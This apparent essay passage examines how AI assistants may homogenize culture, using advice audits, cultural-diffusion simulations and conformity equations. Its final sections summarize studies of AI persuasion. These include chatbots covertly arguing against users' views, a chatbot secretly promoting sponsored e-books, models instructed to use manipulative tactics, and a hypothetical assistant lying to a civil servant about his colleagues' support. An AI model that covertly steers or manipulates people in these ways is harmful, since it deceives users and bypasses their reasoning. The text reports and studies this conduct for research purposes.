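| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |

The models' advice varied by user. Advice to Hindi speakers scored close to the middle of the scale, more than a point below advice to Americans. But for every country except India, the advice stayed on the individualist side under all three conditions. For example, a Nigerian who writes in English without mentioning a country sends the same words as an American, so the model has no basis for departing from its default.

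Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with the values that people in each country reported to the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and was 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as deferential and group-minded.

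These gaps are less reliable than the scores in the table. To compare survey answers with advice, the study converted national averages to the same five-point scale, and some of the results were exactly 1 or 5. Four of Japan's ten benchmarks are 5, so no advice on those dilemmas could have counted as too individualist. Nigeria has two benchmarks of 1 and two of 1.09, so almost any advice on those four dilemmas would count as too individualist. The survey questions also match the dilemmas only loosely. For example, the study used views on divorce to represent views on arranged marriage.

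The advice varied by subject. It was most individualist, relative to the survey, on women's careers and arranged marriage, but all three models tended to recommend caution when the question was whether to challenge a manager's bad decision. Jeripity Venkata suggests that they learned this from management guides and similar professional writing. Models may therefore absorb the conventions of the people who write about each subject more than those of a national culture. Their advice on marriage would then come from therapists and self-help authors, and their advice on bosses from personnel departments.

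Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 13 survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, tax evasion and political violence can ever be justified. They asked the questions in the languages interviewers had used in each country and compared the model's answers with those of that country's population.

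The model's answers changed with the language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries also differed less in the model's answers than in the surveys, while differences between countries within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

This compression came mainly from personal questions such as homosexuality, abortion and divorce, where the model's answers clustered within the range typical of Western countries. On cheating and bribery, it condemned nearly everything in every language. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's do. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and giving a number from 1 to 10 differs greatly from giving advice about a marriage. But Vicario and colleagues show that a model can speak many languages fluently without reproducing the moral differences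 between the people who speak them.

### Western and Chinese models

If models inherit the culture of their makers, a country could balance an American assistant with a Chinese one. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) support this idea in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, where they found that Western models consistently prioritized values such as autonomy and Chinese models consistently prioritized values such as harmony.

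Other comparisons have found no such division. *LLMs and Cultural Values* put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages and collected 332,640 answers. Models of all origins gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance. Their answers leaned toward the values of wealthy, mostly Western countries: the Netherlands, Germany and Japan as well as the United States.

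*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5, made by the Chinese company Baidu, on eight tests that psychologists have used to distinguish East Asians from North Americans. For tests that required drawing, the study used one American and one Chinese image generator. In one test, participants choose which two of a seagull, the sky and a dog belong together. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, and Americans more often pair it with the dog.

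Neither the model's origin nor the language of the prompt reliably predicted which human pattern the answers would follow. The American models often gave answers more typical of East Asians. On some tests about emotion, the answers were uniformly cheerful, like those of a helpful assistant, which Hu and colleagues attribute to training on human feedback. They conclude that models have a "machine culture" of their own, which mixes tendencies from many sources and changes with the prompt.

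The studies used different models and different tests, so they do not strictly contradict one another. Together they make it doubtful that a model's habits are determined by where it was made. If they are not, a second foreign supplier would help a country stay independent more than it would help it stay distinct, because both assistants might nudge its people in much the same direction. Societies could also converge on manners that no society had before, such as the assistants' constant cheerfulness.

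### Telling the assistant where you are

The easiest remedy is to give the model more information. Writing in the local language is one way to do this, but its effects vary between models. When Jeripity Venkata's prompts already named the country, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more group-oriented and Gemini's slightly more individualist, and made no significant difference to GPT-5.4's.

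In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, asking a model to answer from a particular culture's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's survey results than prompting it in that country's language did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. Even with the culture named, the models still leaned toward the same four countries.

Naming a country can also call up a stereotype. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, describes a study of how eight models represent the similarities between 170 countries. Neighbouring countries share ingredients and ways of cooking, but all eight models treated food as if it were as specific to a country as its currency. This error is the opposite of homogenization, because a model that reduces each cuisine to a national dish makes countries look more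 different than they are. The study did not include the large closed models.

A person's country is also a poor guide to what she wants. The Nigerian woman whose husband expects her to stop working may have come to an assistant because everyone around her has already given her the local answer. If the model defers more to families because she mentions Nigeria, its advice moves away from her own view toward the average Nigerian's. The dissenters who matter to Macedo's defence of self-government would have reason to prefer an assistant that asks about their circumstances.

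Asking users questions does seem to help. In a second experiment that MBZUAI reports, six models recommended recipes to simulated users based on the breakfast habits of ten real people. The models that asked better questions gave recipes that suited the users better. But seven of those people read a sample of the conversations and found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

None of this helps when there is nowhere to type an instruction. The writers in the autocomplete experiment could tell GPT-4o that they were Indian only by working it into their essays. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that autocomplete software should ask for a personal profile or samples of the user's writing before making suggestions. This would take users a few minutes, and software companies generally try to avoid asking them to set anything up.

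### Local fine-tuning and national models

A government that doesn't want to leave the matter to each user can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on local material. This costs far less than pretraining a model from scratch, but it can fail.

Sahu and colleagues tried two methods on small multilingual models. First, they trained a finished model further on only the culturally tagged part of a general instruction collection. Its score on a test of social norms in different countries rose by 0.2 percentage points, while its maths score fell by 5. Then they trained an unfinished model on the whole collection, with samples labelled by culture, place, subject and the like. Compared with the same training without labels, the social norms score was 8 points higher and the maths score was no lower. Scores on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell slightly under both methods.

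The second method worked better because the model kept all its other training data and learned which parts belonged to which setting. But labels can't add material that the data lack, so a ministry that wants a model to write as its citizens do may have to commission new material from them. The Aya Dataset shows that people can produce such material. A large multilingual community of volunteers wrote it, and 68% of its prompts have cultural content, compared with 12% of the general instruction collection.

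Most national models will start from a foreign one. Only a few countries can develop the most advanced models themselves, according to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), so the company proposes to adapt its global model for the rest. It is testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

OpenAI limits such adaptations. Localizing ChatGPT may affect its language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires the company to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. These limits protect an Estonian student from a government that wants to rewrite history, but they also mean that an American company decides how far Estonia's version may differ from everyone else's.

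The rule about facts does not settle how to handle values. Suppose Rawls's imaginary Kazanistan orders a localized tutor and asks it to explain why only believers of one religion may hold certain offices. The tutor can state the law accurately. Whether it may also present the arrangement as reasonable depends on whether the company treats this as a matter of local norms, which it says it wants to respect, or of balance, which it will not change.

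With an open-weight model, Kazanistan could make that decision itself, but it would still inherit whatever the model had learned in pretraining. *Fluent but Foreign*, a 2025 study cited by Sahu and colleagues, concludes that even regional models lack cultural alignment. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that when developers train small models to imitate a large one, later improvements to the large model's defaults may not reach the copies already running on people's phones.

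A country may control its AI by running its own copy of a foreign model, but its citizens' letters may still sound like everyone else's.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic addresses this problem in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Claude should behave and which the company uses in training. It notes that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic wants Claude to favour approaches that support good reasoning over "excessive dependence on AI or a homogenization of views".

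OpenAI similarly wants its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and to be willing to explore any topic from any perspective. This addresses deliberate persuasion more directly than defaults, because a model can suggest Christmas to a Hindu, and the user can accept, without either having an agenda.

Anthropic comes closer to the problem of defaults in a passage about harmful requests. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because Claude's way of answering is more like a policy than an individual choice. The exercise works equally well for harmless messages. If 1,000 people ask whether to accept an arranged marriage without mentioning a country, some will live where refusing is easy and others where it would mean losing their family. To serve all of them, an assistant might ask about the family before giving advice.

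These are statements of intent, and the studies described here do not test whether Anthropic's has worked. Jeripity Venkata's audit tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before the constitution. The constitution's statement is also about views, so a model could follow it closely and still lead people in different countries to write leave requests the same way.

Anthropic tries to prevent homogenization by protecting each user's right to reach her own conclusions by her own reasoning. This is a good defence against a model that pushes everyone toward one opinion, but it can still favor one culture's view of who should decide. Whether a marriage is one person's decision or a family's is among the questions on which societies differ most. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, one of the AI judges rated the advice higher on promoting personal autonomy than on anything else, about 4.6 out of 5 on average.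 When a model tells every user that the choice is hers alone, she can still choose either way, but the advice assumes that the individual should decide rather than the family.

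## How individual choices add up to a common culture

When someone accepts an AI assistant's phrasing in a letter, it changes only that letter. Her colleagues read it, and some of them write their next letters the same way. The company that makes the assistant may later train a new version on text that includes all these letters. Researchers use simulations and equations to work out where this leads over decades. These methods can show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether the assumptions are true. The equations for competing languages cover a single choice between two options, while a culture involves many choices at once, and how much people pick up from each other may depend on how much they already share.

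### Why copying does not always end in one culture

In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked why differences persist if people become more alike whenever they interact. He simulated 100 villages on a ten-by-ten grid. Each village's culture has five features, such as language, religion or style of dress. Each feature takes one of ten values, or "traits", so a culture can be written as five digits, such as 82330. The digits are random at the start.

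It then repeats one step many thousands of times. It picks a village and one of its immediate neighbours. The chance that the two interact equals the share of features on which they match. If they interact, the first village copies one trait from the other. In Axelrod's example, village 82330 matches its southern neighbour on the last two digits, so they have a 40% chance of interacting. If the village copies its neighbour's first digit, it becomes 62330. The two then match on three features, which raises their chance of interacting next time to 60%.

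In Axelrod's simulation, every interaction makes two villages more alike, yet only 14 of 100 runs ended with a single culture, and the median run ended with three. Change stops once every pair of neighbours is either identical or has nothing in common, because neighbours with nothing in common never interact. Differences in the simulation last only between societies that share no features, since sharing even one can lead them to share the rest.

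Axelrod was surprised to find that every run ended with a single culture when he doubled the number of features from five to ten. The added features gave neighbours more chances to match on something. With five features, raising the number of traits per feature from ten to fifteen increased the average number of surviving cultures from 3.2 to 20.

In Axelrod's model, wider contact reduced diversity. Across several settings, an average of 3.4 cultures survived when each village had four neighbours, and 1.5 when it had twelve. Axelrod notes that random long-distance contact, which modern media and technology make possible, removes the diversity that local contact sustains. Large cultures also tended to absorb similar small ones, even though villages were equally likely to copy in either direction. The border between two cultures drifts at random and usually reaches the nearer edge of the map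 first, so the smaller culture disappears. A small society could lose its customs this way without anyone preferring the larger society's.

The simulation matches real cultures poorly in at least one respect. Very large simulated territories end up with fewer cultures than medium-sized ones, because traits circulate for longer and dissolve more of the borders between cultures. But Axelrod found a study of the Solomon Islands in which larger islands had more languages. Real languages drift apart over time, which the simulation doesn't model.

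Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, note that Axelrod's separate cultures collapse when traits sometimes change at random, because a chance match lets two unlike neighbours start to interact. Rodríguez and Moreno (2010), in *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence*, say the range of random change that preserves diversity is extremely narrow. Separate cultures lasted much better when people followed what several neighbours did instead of copying one at a time. Flache and Macy conclude that groups may sustain global diversity by discouraging experiments and innovation. If so, the societies most likely to stay distinct are those that make life hardest for dissenters, the people Macedo wanted rulers to answer.

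### One broadcaster for everyone

Later researchers added to Axelrod's simulation a broadcaster that acts as an extra neighbour to everyone and whose traits never change. In *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci (2005) simulated 2,500 people with ten features and 35 possible traits per feature. Without a broadcaster, everyone ended up with the same culture, which could be any culture. With a weak broadcaster, everyone adopted its culture. But when people turned to the broadcaster more than about 5% of the time, the population split into many cultures, and a stronger broadcaster produced more of them.

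This seems to suggest that a very influential foreign power would protect diversity. Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, show why that would be the wrong lesson. A broadcaster cannot directly influence someone who shares none of its traits. If there are $F$ features with $q$ traits each, and everyone starts at random, the share of people out of its reach is

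$$\left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right)^{F}$$

With ten features and 35 possible traits for each, about 75% of people start with no trait in common with the broadcaster, so it can't influence them directly. When the broadcaster is weak, they have time to pick up some of its traits from their neighbours, and it can then influence them. A strong broadcaster leaves too little time for this.

Peres and Fontanari ran their own simulations with five features and five traits, with 33% of people starting out of the broadcaster's reach. The broadcaster's culture always ended up larger than all the others combined, and in large populations the others had about three members each. So many cultures survive under a strong broadcaster, but only one is large.

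An AI assistant has something in common with almost everyone, because it writes in the user's language about the user's family. Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez (2008), in *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field*, modeled a broadcaster that likewise has something in common with everyone. They had in mind advertisers, who always try to share something with their audience. In one version, a person who matched the broadcaster on none of four features still had a one-in-five chance of interacting with it when they met. The researchers also varied how much people trusted the broadcaster. With complete trust, everyone adopted its culture, even when there were so many possible traits that separate cultures would otherwise have survived.

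When trust in the broadcaster was low, the population could still merge into one culture, but that culture had none of the broadcaster's traits. This is partly because the simulation's rules make people who distrust the broadcaster readily drop any trait they share with it. But the result suggests that societies could also become alike without resembling the dominant power, if they all reject the same things.

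None of these simulations has separate countries, but *A Model for Cross-Cultural Reciprocal Interactions through Mass Media* (González-Avella, Cosenza and San Miguel, 2012) simulated two populations that each receive the other's most common traits through the media. Depending on the settings, both populations adopted the same culture, one became uniform while the other broke into fragments, or each settled on its own culture. The last outcome occurred only when media influence was weak. These results are too varied to forecast what AI will do, but they refute the simple argument that contact must end in uniformity.

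### Three ways to share an AI model

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, developed equations for people who write with AI. They describe a person's style by how often she uses various forms, such as a formal greeting. Each writer $i$ has a preferred style $r_i$, which stays fixed, and the AI model has a style $q$. Conformity, $\lambda$, is how far a writer moves from her own preference toward the AI's style, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Over time, her style settles at

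$$a_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\,q$$

Suppose a writer in Kazanistan wants to open 80% of her letters formally, an American wants to open 20% of his formally, and the AI opens 30% of its letters that way. If both writers have a conformity of 0.5, she ends up at 55% and he ends up at 25%. The gap between them halves, from 60 points to 30. Thejaswi and colleagues also measure diversity by squaring such gaps, and by that measure it falls to a quarter of its original value.

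Subtracting one writer's style from the other's removes the AI's style from the equation:

$$a_i - a_j = (1-\lambda)(r_i - r_j)$$

If the two writers conformed equally to an AI's defaults, neutral defaults would therefore bring them as close together as American ones would. The defaults determine what the writers converge on, and so which of them has to change more. Removing an American slant from an assistant would make this convergence fairer without reducing it.

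In the second arrangement, the developer keeps retraining the shared AI model on what its users write. Its style settles at an average of its users' preferences, and its original style eventually stops mattering. If the two writers count equally, the AI ends up at 50%, the Kazanistani at 65% and the American at 35%. If American text makes up 90% of the training data, the three end up at 26%, 53% and 23%, respectively. The gap between the writers is 30 points in both cases. If everyone conforms equally, retraining moves the common norm but doesn't bring people closer to each other.

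People who conform less have more influence on the norm. A writer who mostly accepts the AI's phrasing adds little new to its training data, so writers who keep their own phrasing do more to change the AI's style. In simulations of 100 writers with varying conformity, diversity fell somewhat more when the AI was retrained on their writing than when it stayed fixed.

The third arrangement gives each writer a personalized AI model. Part of its retraining uses her own text, and the rest uses everyone's. If $\rho$ is the part that comes from her own text, the gap between two writers shrinks to

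$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

of its original size. At $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 2/3$, this is 0.75. The gap between the Kazanistani and the American falls from 60 points to 45, and squared diversity falls to 0.56 of its original level instead of 0.25. If all the retraining uses her own text, nothing is lost. In the simulations, final diversity tripled as $\rho$ rose from 0 to 1.

### Why people conform more than is good for them

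So far, conformity has been a fixed number. Thejaswi and colleagues then let each person choose it, in the version where the AI's style is fixed. A person gains from sounding like the AI, because readers find the familiar style clear and polished. She also loses something by not sounding like herself, and something more by becoming harder to tell apart from others. The letters $b$, $c$ and $\theta$ stand for the strength of these three considerations. In the simplest case, they are the same for everyone, and each person departs from the AI's norm in a different direction. She then increases her conformity until

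$$(b-\theta)(1-\lambda) = c\,\lambda$$

The left side is what she gains by moving slightly closer to the norm, minus the distinctiveness she loses. The right side is the additional loss from sounding less like herself. If $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, the equation becomes $2(1-\lambda) = \lambda$, so she chooses a conformity of $\lambda = 2/3$.

But a difference between two people belongs to both of them. When she moves toward the norm, everyone else also loses some of their contrast with her, and she has no reason to count that loss. Counting it means subtracting $\theta$ twice:

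$$(b-2\theta)(1-\lambda) = c\,\lambda$$

With the same numbers, the best level of conformity for the group is 1/2. People would then keep half of what sets them apart from the norm instead of a third. Diversity depends on the square of that share, so it would be 2.25 times as high (1/4 instead of 1/9).

No one can correct this alone. Suppose each person's preferred style starts at a distance of 1 from the norm. If one person cuts her conformity from 2/3 to 1/2 while the others stay at 2/3, she loses about 0.04 units of wellbeing and the others together gain about 0.07. She would need some reason to accept that loss, or a way to get the others to conform less too.

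The loss of wellbeing is much smaller than the loss of diversity. At a conformity of 2/3, people still get eight ninths of the most they could gain from a shared norm. Some conformity is good for everyone in this example, but people conform too much. In other cases, everyone would be better off with no conformity at all. For example, if $b$ is 1.5 and the other numbers stay the same, this is true, yet each person chooses a conformity of 1/3.

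If nobody cares about being distinctive, convergence is harmless. With $\theta = 0$, $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, people choose a conformity of 3/4, which is higher than before and is also the best level for the group. Converging is then like agreeing on a format for dates. So the harm in the theory depends on how much people value their differences, which Thejaswi and colleagues assume rather than estimate. They add that readers and students who enjoy a variety of styles would also lose from conformity, and that counting them would lower the best level further.

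Their result also depends on defining distinctiveness as a person's average distance from everyone else. By that definition, someone who never uses AI still loses distinctiveness when others conform. If people valued rarity instead, she could gain, like the sender of the only handwritten letter in a pile of printed ones. That reward would encourage some people to leave the norm.

Applying the theory to whole societies requires more caution. It describes writing style, not beliefs or institutions. Thejaswi and colleagues have not fitted it to data, and they leave out the influence of schools, coworkers and other media. The theory also assumes that individuals benefit from being different from everyone, including their compatriots, whereas a society is distinct partly because its members resemble one another. When a Kazanistani gives up a local greeting, it becomes less useful to other Kazanistanis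 as a shared custom. The theory has no term for that loss to others, which would be another reason why people conform too much to a global norm.

### Diversity in groups that use AI

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tests part of this theory with an experiment on metaphors. Dong and Yakura asked native and non-native English speakers to write creative metaphors. Some wrote alone, some got both a metaphor and an explanation of it from an AI model, and some thought of their own metaphors and had the AI help only with the explanation. Dong and Yakura then measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the average of its group. The closer the metaphors are to that average, the less diverse the group is.

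| How people wrote | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Own metaphor, AI helps explain it | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers produced a more varied collection of metaphors than the native speakers. They kept that advantage when they thought of the metaphors themselves, but it was too small to detect when the AI suggested them. The evidence that AI reduced the advantage is weak, because the reduction was not statistically significant. There is much clearer evidence that diversity fell overall when the AI supplied the ideas.

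When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, however, the people who had used AI only for explanations also became more alike. This fits Burtch's finding that the wording of computer code converged but the approaches did not. People who had their own ideas before turning to the AI kept them.

Another 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing which ones AI had helped with. They gave higher ratings to writers who had used the AI's ideas, so each writer had a reason to use them even though this made the group's metaphors less diverse. Thejaswi and colleagues describe the same conflict, but here it arises because the AI's suggestions were good, not because readers wanted everyone to sound the same.

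Non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language were an exception. AI ideas raised their ratings without the same loss of diversity across the group. About 37% of the non-native speakers in the AI conditions chose to work this way, and their metaphors were the most varied, though they may have differed from the others in other ways. If the result holds up, translation would let people contribute to an English-language discussion without having to think in English first.

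### What retraining adds

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that people absorb AI's phrasing into their own speech and writing, which reinforces convergence. As evidence that people absorb this phrasing, Thejaswi and colleagues cite studies that found growing use of expressions associated with AI in academic papers and presentations. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that AI had drafted, so this does not prove that their own habits changed.

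The second half of the cycle happens only if AI models learn from the altered text. Thejaswi and colleagues cite research which found that repeated training on AI-generated text can degrade a model and make it lose the rarer parts of the original data. This is a reason to doubt their own result that retraining only moves the norm, because their equations assume that a retrained model exactly reproduces the average of its users' styles. A real model might drop rare forms altogether, and a small society's customs are rare in a global collection of text. But the research on retraining measures what models produce, not how people and models adapt to each other over many rounds.

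In some simulations in Axelrod's tradition, the broadcaster keeps switching to whatever traits are most common, which is roughly equivalent to retraining. *Local versus global interactions in nonequilibrium transitions* reports that such a broadcaster has much the same effect as one with a fixed message. Cosenza, Gavidia and González-Avella (2020), in *Against mass media trends*, found that a minority with nothing in common with the broadcaster could grow to almost half the population. This happened only when each person had contact with a sizeable share of the others, which let people outside the broadcaster's reach find each other and merge. Even then, the population went from hundreds of cultures to two.

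### Tailoring AI to a person or to a country

A developer could also retrain a separate model for each country on only that country's text. The equations of Thejaswi and colleagues can show how this compares with personalization. Suppose two Kazanistanis prefer to open 90% and 70% of their letters formally, and two Americans 30% and 10%. The table shows the gaps that remain if everyone has a conformity of 0.5.

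| Arrangement | Gap between the countries' averages | Gap between compatriots |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 points | 20 points |
| One AI model for everyone | 30 points | 10 points |
| Personalized AI models ($\rho = 2/3$) | 45 points | 15 points |
| One AI model per country | 60 points | 10 points |

With one AI model for everyone, differences between countries and differences within them shrink by the same proportion. A measure that compares the two, such as the fixation index, could therefore stay the same even though the standard deviation of national averages would fall by half. The proportions may differ in practice. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, AI made it harder to guess a writer's country, which would not happen if every difference shrank by the same proportion.

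Thejaswi and colleagues assume that preferences never change, but children learn what a proper letter looks like from the letters around them. If each generation grew up preferring the style the previous one ended up with, the gap between the countries after three generations would be 7.5 points with one AI model for everyone and about 25 with personalized models. With one model per country, it would still be 60, but the gap between people in the same country would have fallen from 20 points to 2.5.

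A separate AI model for each country best prevents cultural homogenization, but it does so by drawing everyone in a country toward the national average. A personalized model would do more to help a Kazanistani who prefers informal letters sound like herself. The figures also overstate how well national models do, because they are based on the assumption that retraining eventually removes every trace of the foreign model that most of them start from.

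Personalization works in these equations because the AI learns from the person's own writing. A description of the person may not be enough. Dong and Yakura also had AI models write metaphors on their own in the role of each participant, using details such as age, education and first language. Every group of simulated writers was less diverse than every group of real ones, including the people who had taken the AI's ideas. The most diverse simulated group, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about 75% of the diversity of people writing without AI. Unlike a simulated user, a real one could reject suggestions that did not suit her.

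Even an AI that learned each person's style perfectly might not preserve a society's culture. In the equations, such an AI leaves national averages unchanged, because people's preferences are given at the start and persist without reinforcement. In Axelrod's simulation, villages come to share a culture only by copying their neighbours. Peres and Fontanari tested the extreme case where people attend to the broadcaster and never to each other. Those who shared nothing with the broadcaster kept their original cultures and never formed a common one. A young Kazanistani who learns to write letters from an assistant that reflects her own habits, rather than from her aunt, may keep her individuality but never learn the local style.

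## How far AI can persuade people in another country

In cross-border persuasion, a government, firm or group in one country deliberately tries to change what people in another believe or value. This differs from unintended influence, such as the effect an assistant can have on how a young Kazanistani writes letters. A formally tolerant order allows such persuasion, and AI makes it much cheaper because one system can argue with millions of people separately, each in their own language.

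### Argument, concealment and manipulation

Suppose officials in the dominant power want Kazanistan to open its reserved offices to believers of every faith. They could argue openly, through a chatbot that runs under their embassy's name and makes the case to anyone who asks. They could persuade covertly, by getting the maker of Kazanistan's most popular assistant to slip the same case into its answers whenever a user mentions religion or government jobs. The assistant could go further and manipulate users, for instance by falsely telling a nervous civil servant that all his colleagues already support the change and will remember who didn't. Even if the officials did nothing, the assistant's defaults might influence users unintentionally, for instance by leading it to give career advice as though religion had no bearing on who should hold an office.

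Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as offering facts and reasons, being open about the goal and leaving people free to think the matter over. It defines manipulation as getting around people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes a similar distinction between giving people reasons they can inspect and deceiving them.

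Covert persuasion doesn't fit either definition neatly. Every argument the assistant gives may be true, but a user who doesn't know its purpose has no reason to ask what it left out. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) notes that accurate claims can mislead by omission.

Manipulation is not clearly more effective than argument. Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discuss public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, or read one-sided information cards instead. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. On public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic in the first version and 8.8% in the second, yet the two versions changed opinions about equally often,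 and both did better than the cards. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, so giving up those tactics might not make a persuader less effective.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI against skilled human persuaders, with four experiments and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model.

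Some of the human persuaders had come through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and got about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The top prize was £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a non-political subject, and how much further the AI models moved it.

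| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI average. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had worked for. The AI raised the average donation by 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

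The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were very bad at noticing which were false. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that arguments packed with factual claims persuaded best but were less accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more convincing.

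*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of people who believed conspiracy theories, supports part of this explanation. An AI that gave relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade still reduced belief by 11.6 points. But halving the length of the AI's messages, which cut the number of claims by a third, did not detectably weaken the effect. A few facts may be enough when they answer the reasons a person gave for their belief.

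People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people saw an AI's position as fixed, so they had little reason to try to change it.

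### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of the change in opinion fades. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants rated the policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months after the first.

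Paid participants will also sit through arguments that most people would avoid. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

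An open campaign therefore reaches far fewer people than a covert one, but its effect on each of them is large rather than tiny. To have the same total effect as covert argument aimed at every adult in a country, an open campaign would have to draw about one adult in twenty into a conversation like the one in the experiment.

Covert argument could continue for years, however. Suppose it adds 1 point every eight weeks, and 14% of each gain is left after ten months, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up of the AI's effect. If each gain keeps fading at a steady rate, the total levels off at a little over 3 points. If the remaining 14% never fades, the total keeps growing by almost a point a year, which would be over 20 points in a generation. A single follow-up cannot show which is closer to the truth, and nobody has run the experiment for long enough to find out.

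The small effect may also be specific to economic policy, which few people discuss with a chatbot every week. People may ask much more often about children, work and marriage, so a covert persuader would have more chances to influence them on those subjects.

Shopping gives a very different result. In the 2026 study *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants used a chatbot to help them choose an e-book to keep. When the chatbot covertly promoted sponsored books, 61.2% of participants picked one, far more than when the sponsored books merely appeared among the options. People choosing an e-book usually haven't made up their minds and want a recommendation, unlike people who already have a view on taxes and haven't asked anyone to change it. Burtch's distinction between the choices people make themselves and those they leave to the assistant applies here too. A parent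 who asks which children's books to buy, or which charity to support, is in much the same position as the shopper.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world at all. If every campaign and intelligence agency has access to a superhuman persuader, the effects should be visible by now, but the paper finds no evidence of them. A national shift of a point or two would be very hard to detect among everything else that moves opinion, so this lack of evidence is a stronger argument against large effects than against small ones.

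### Other countries, languages and values

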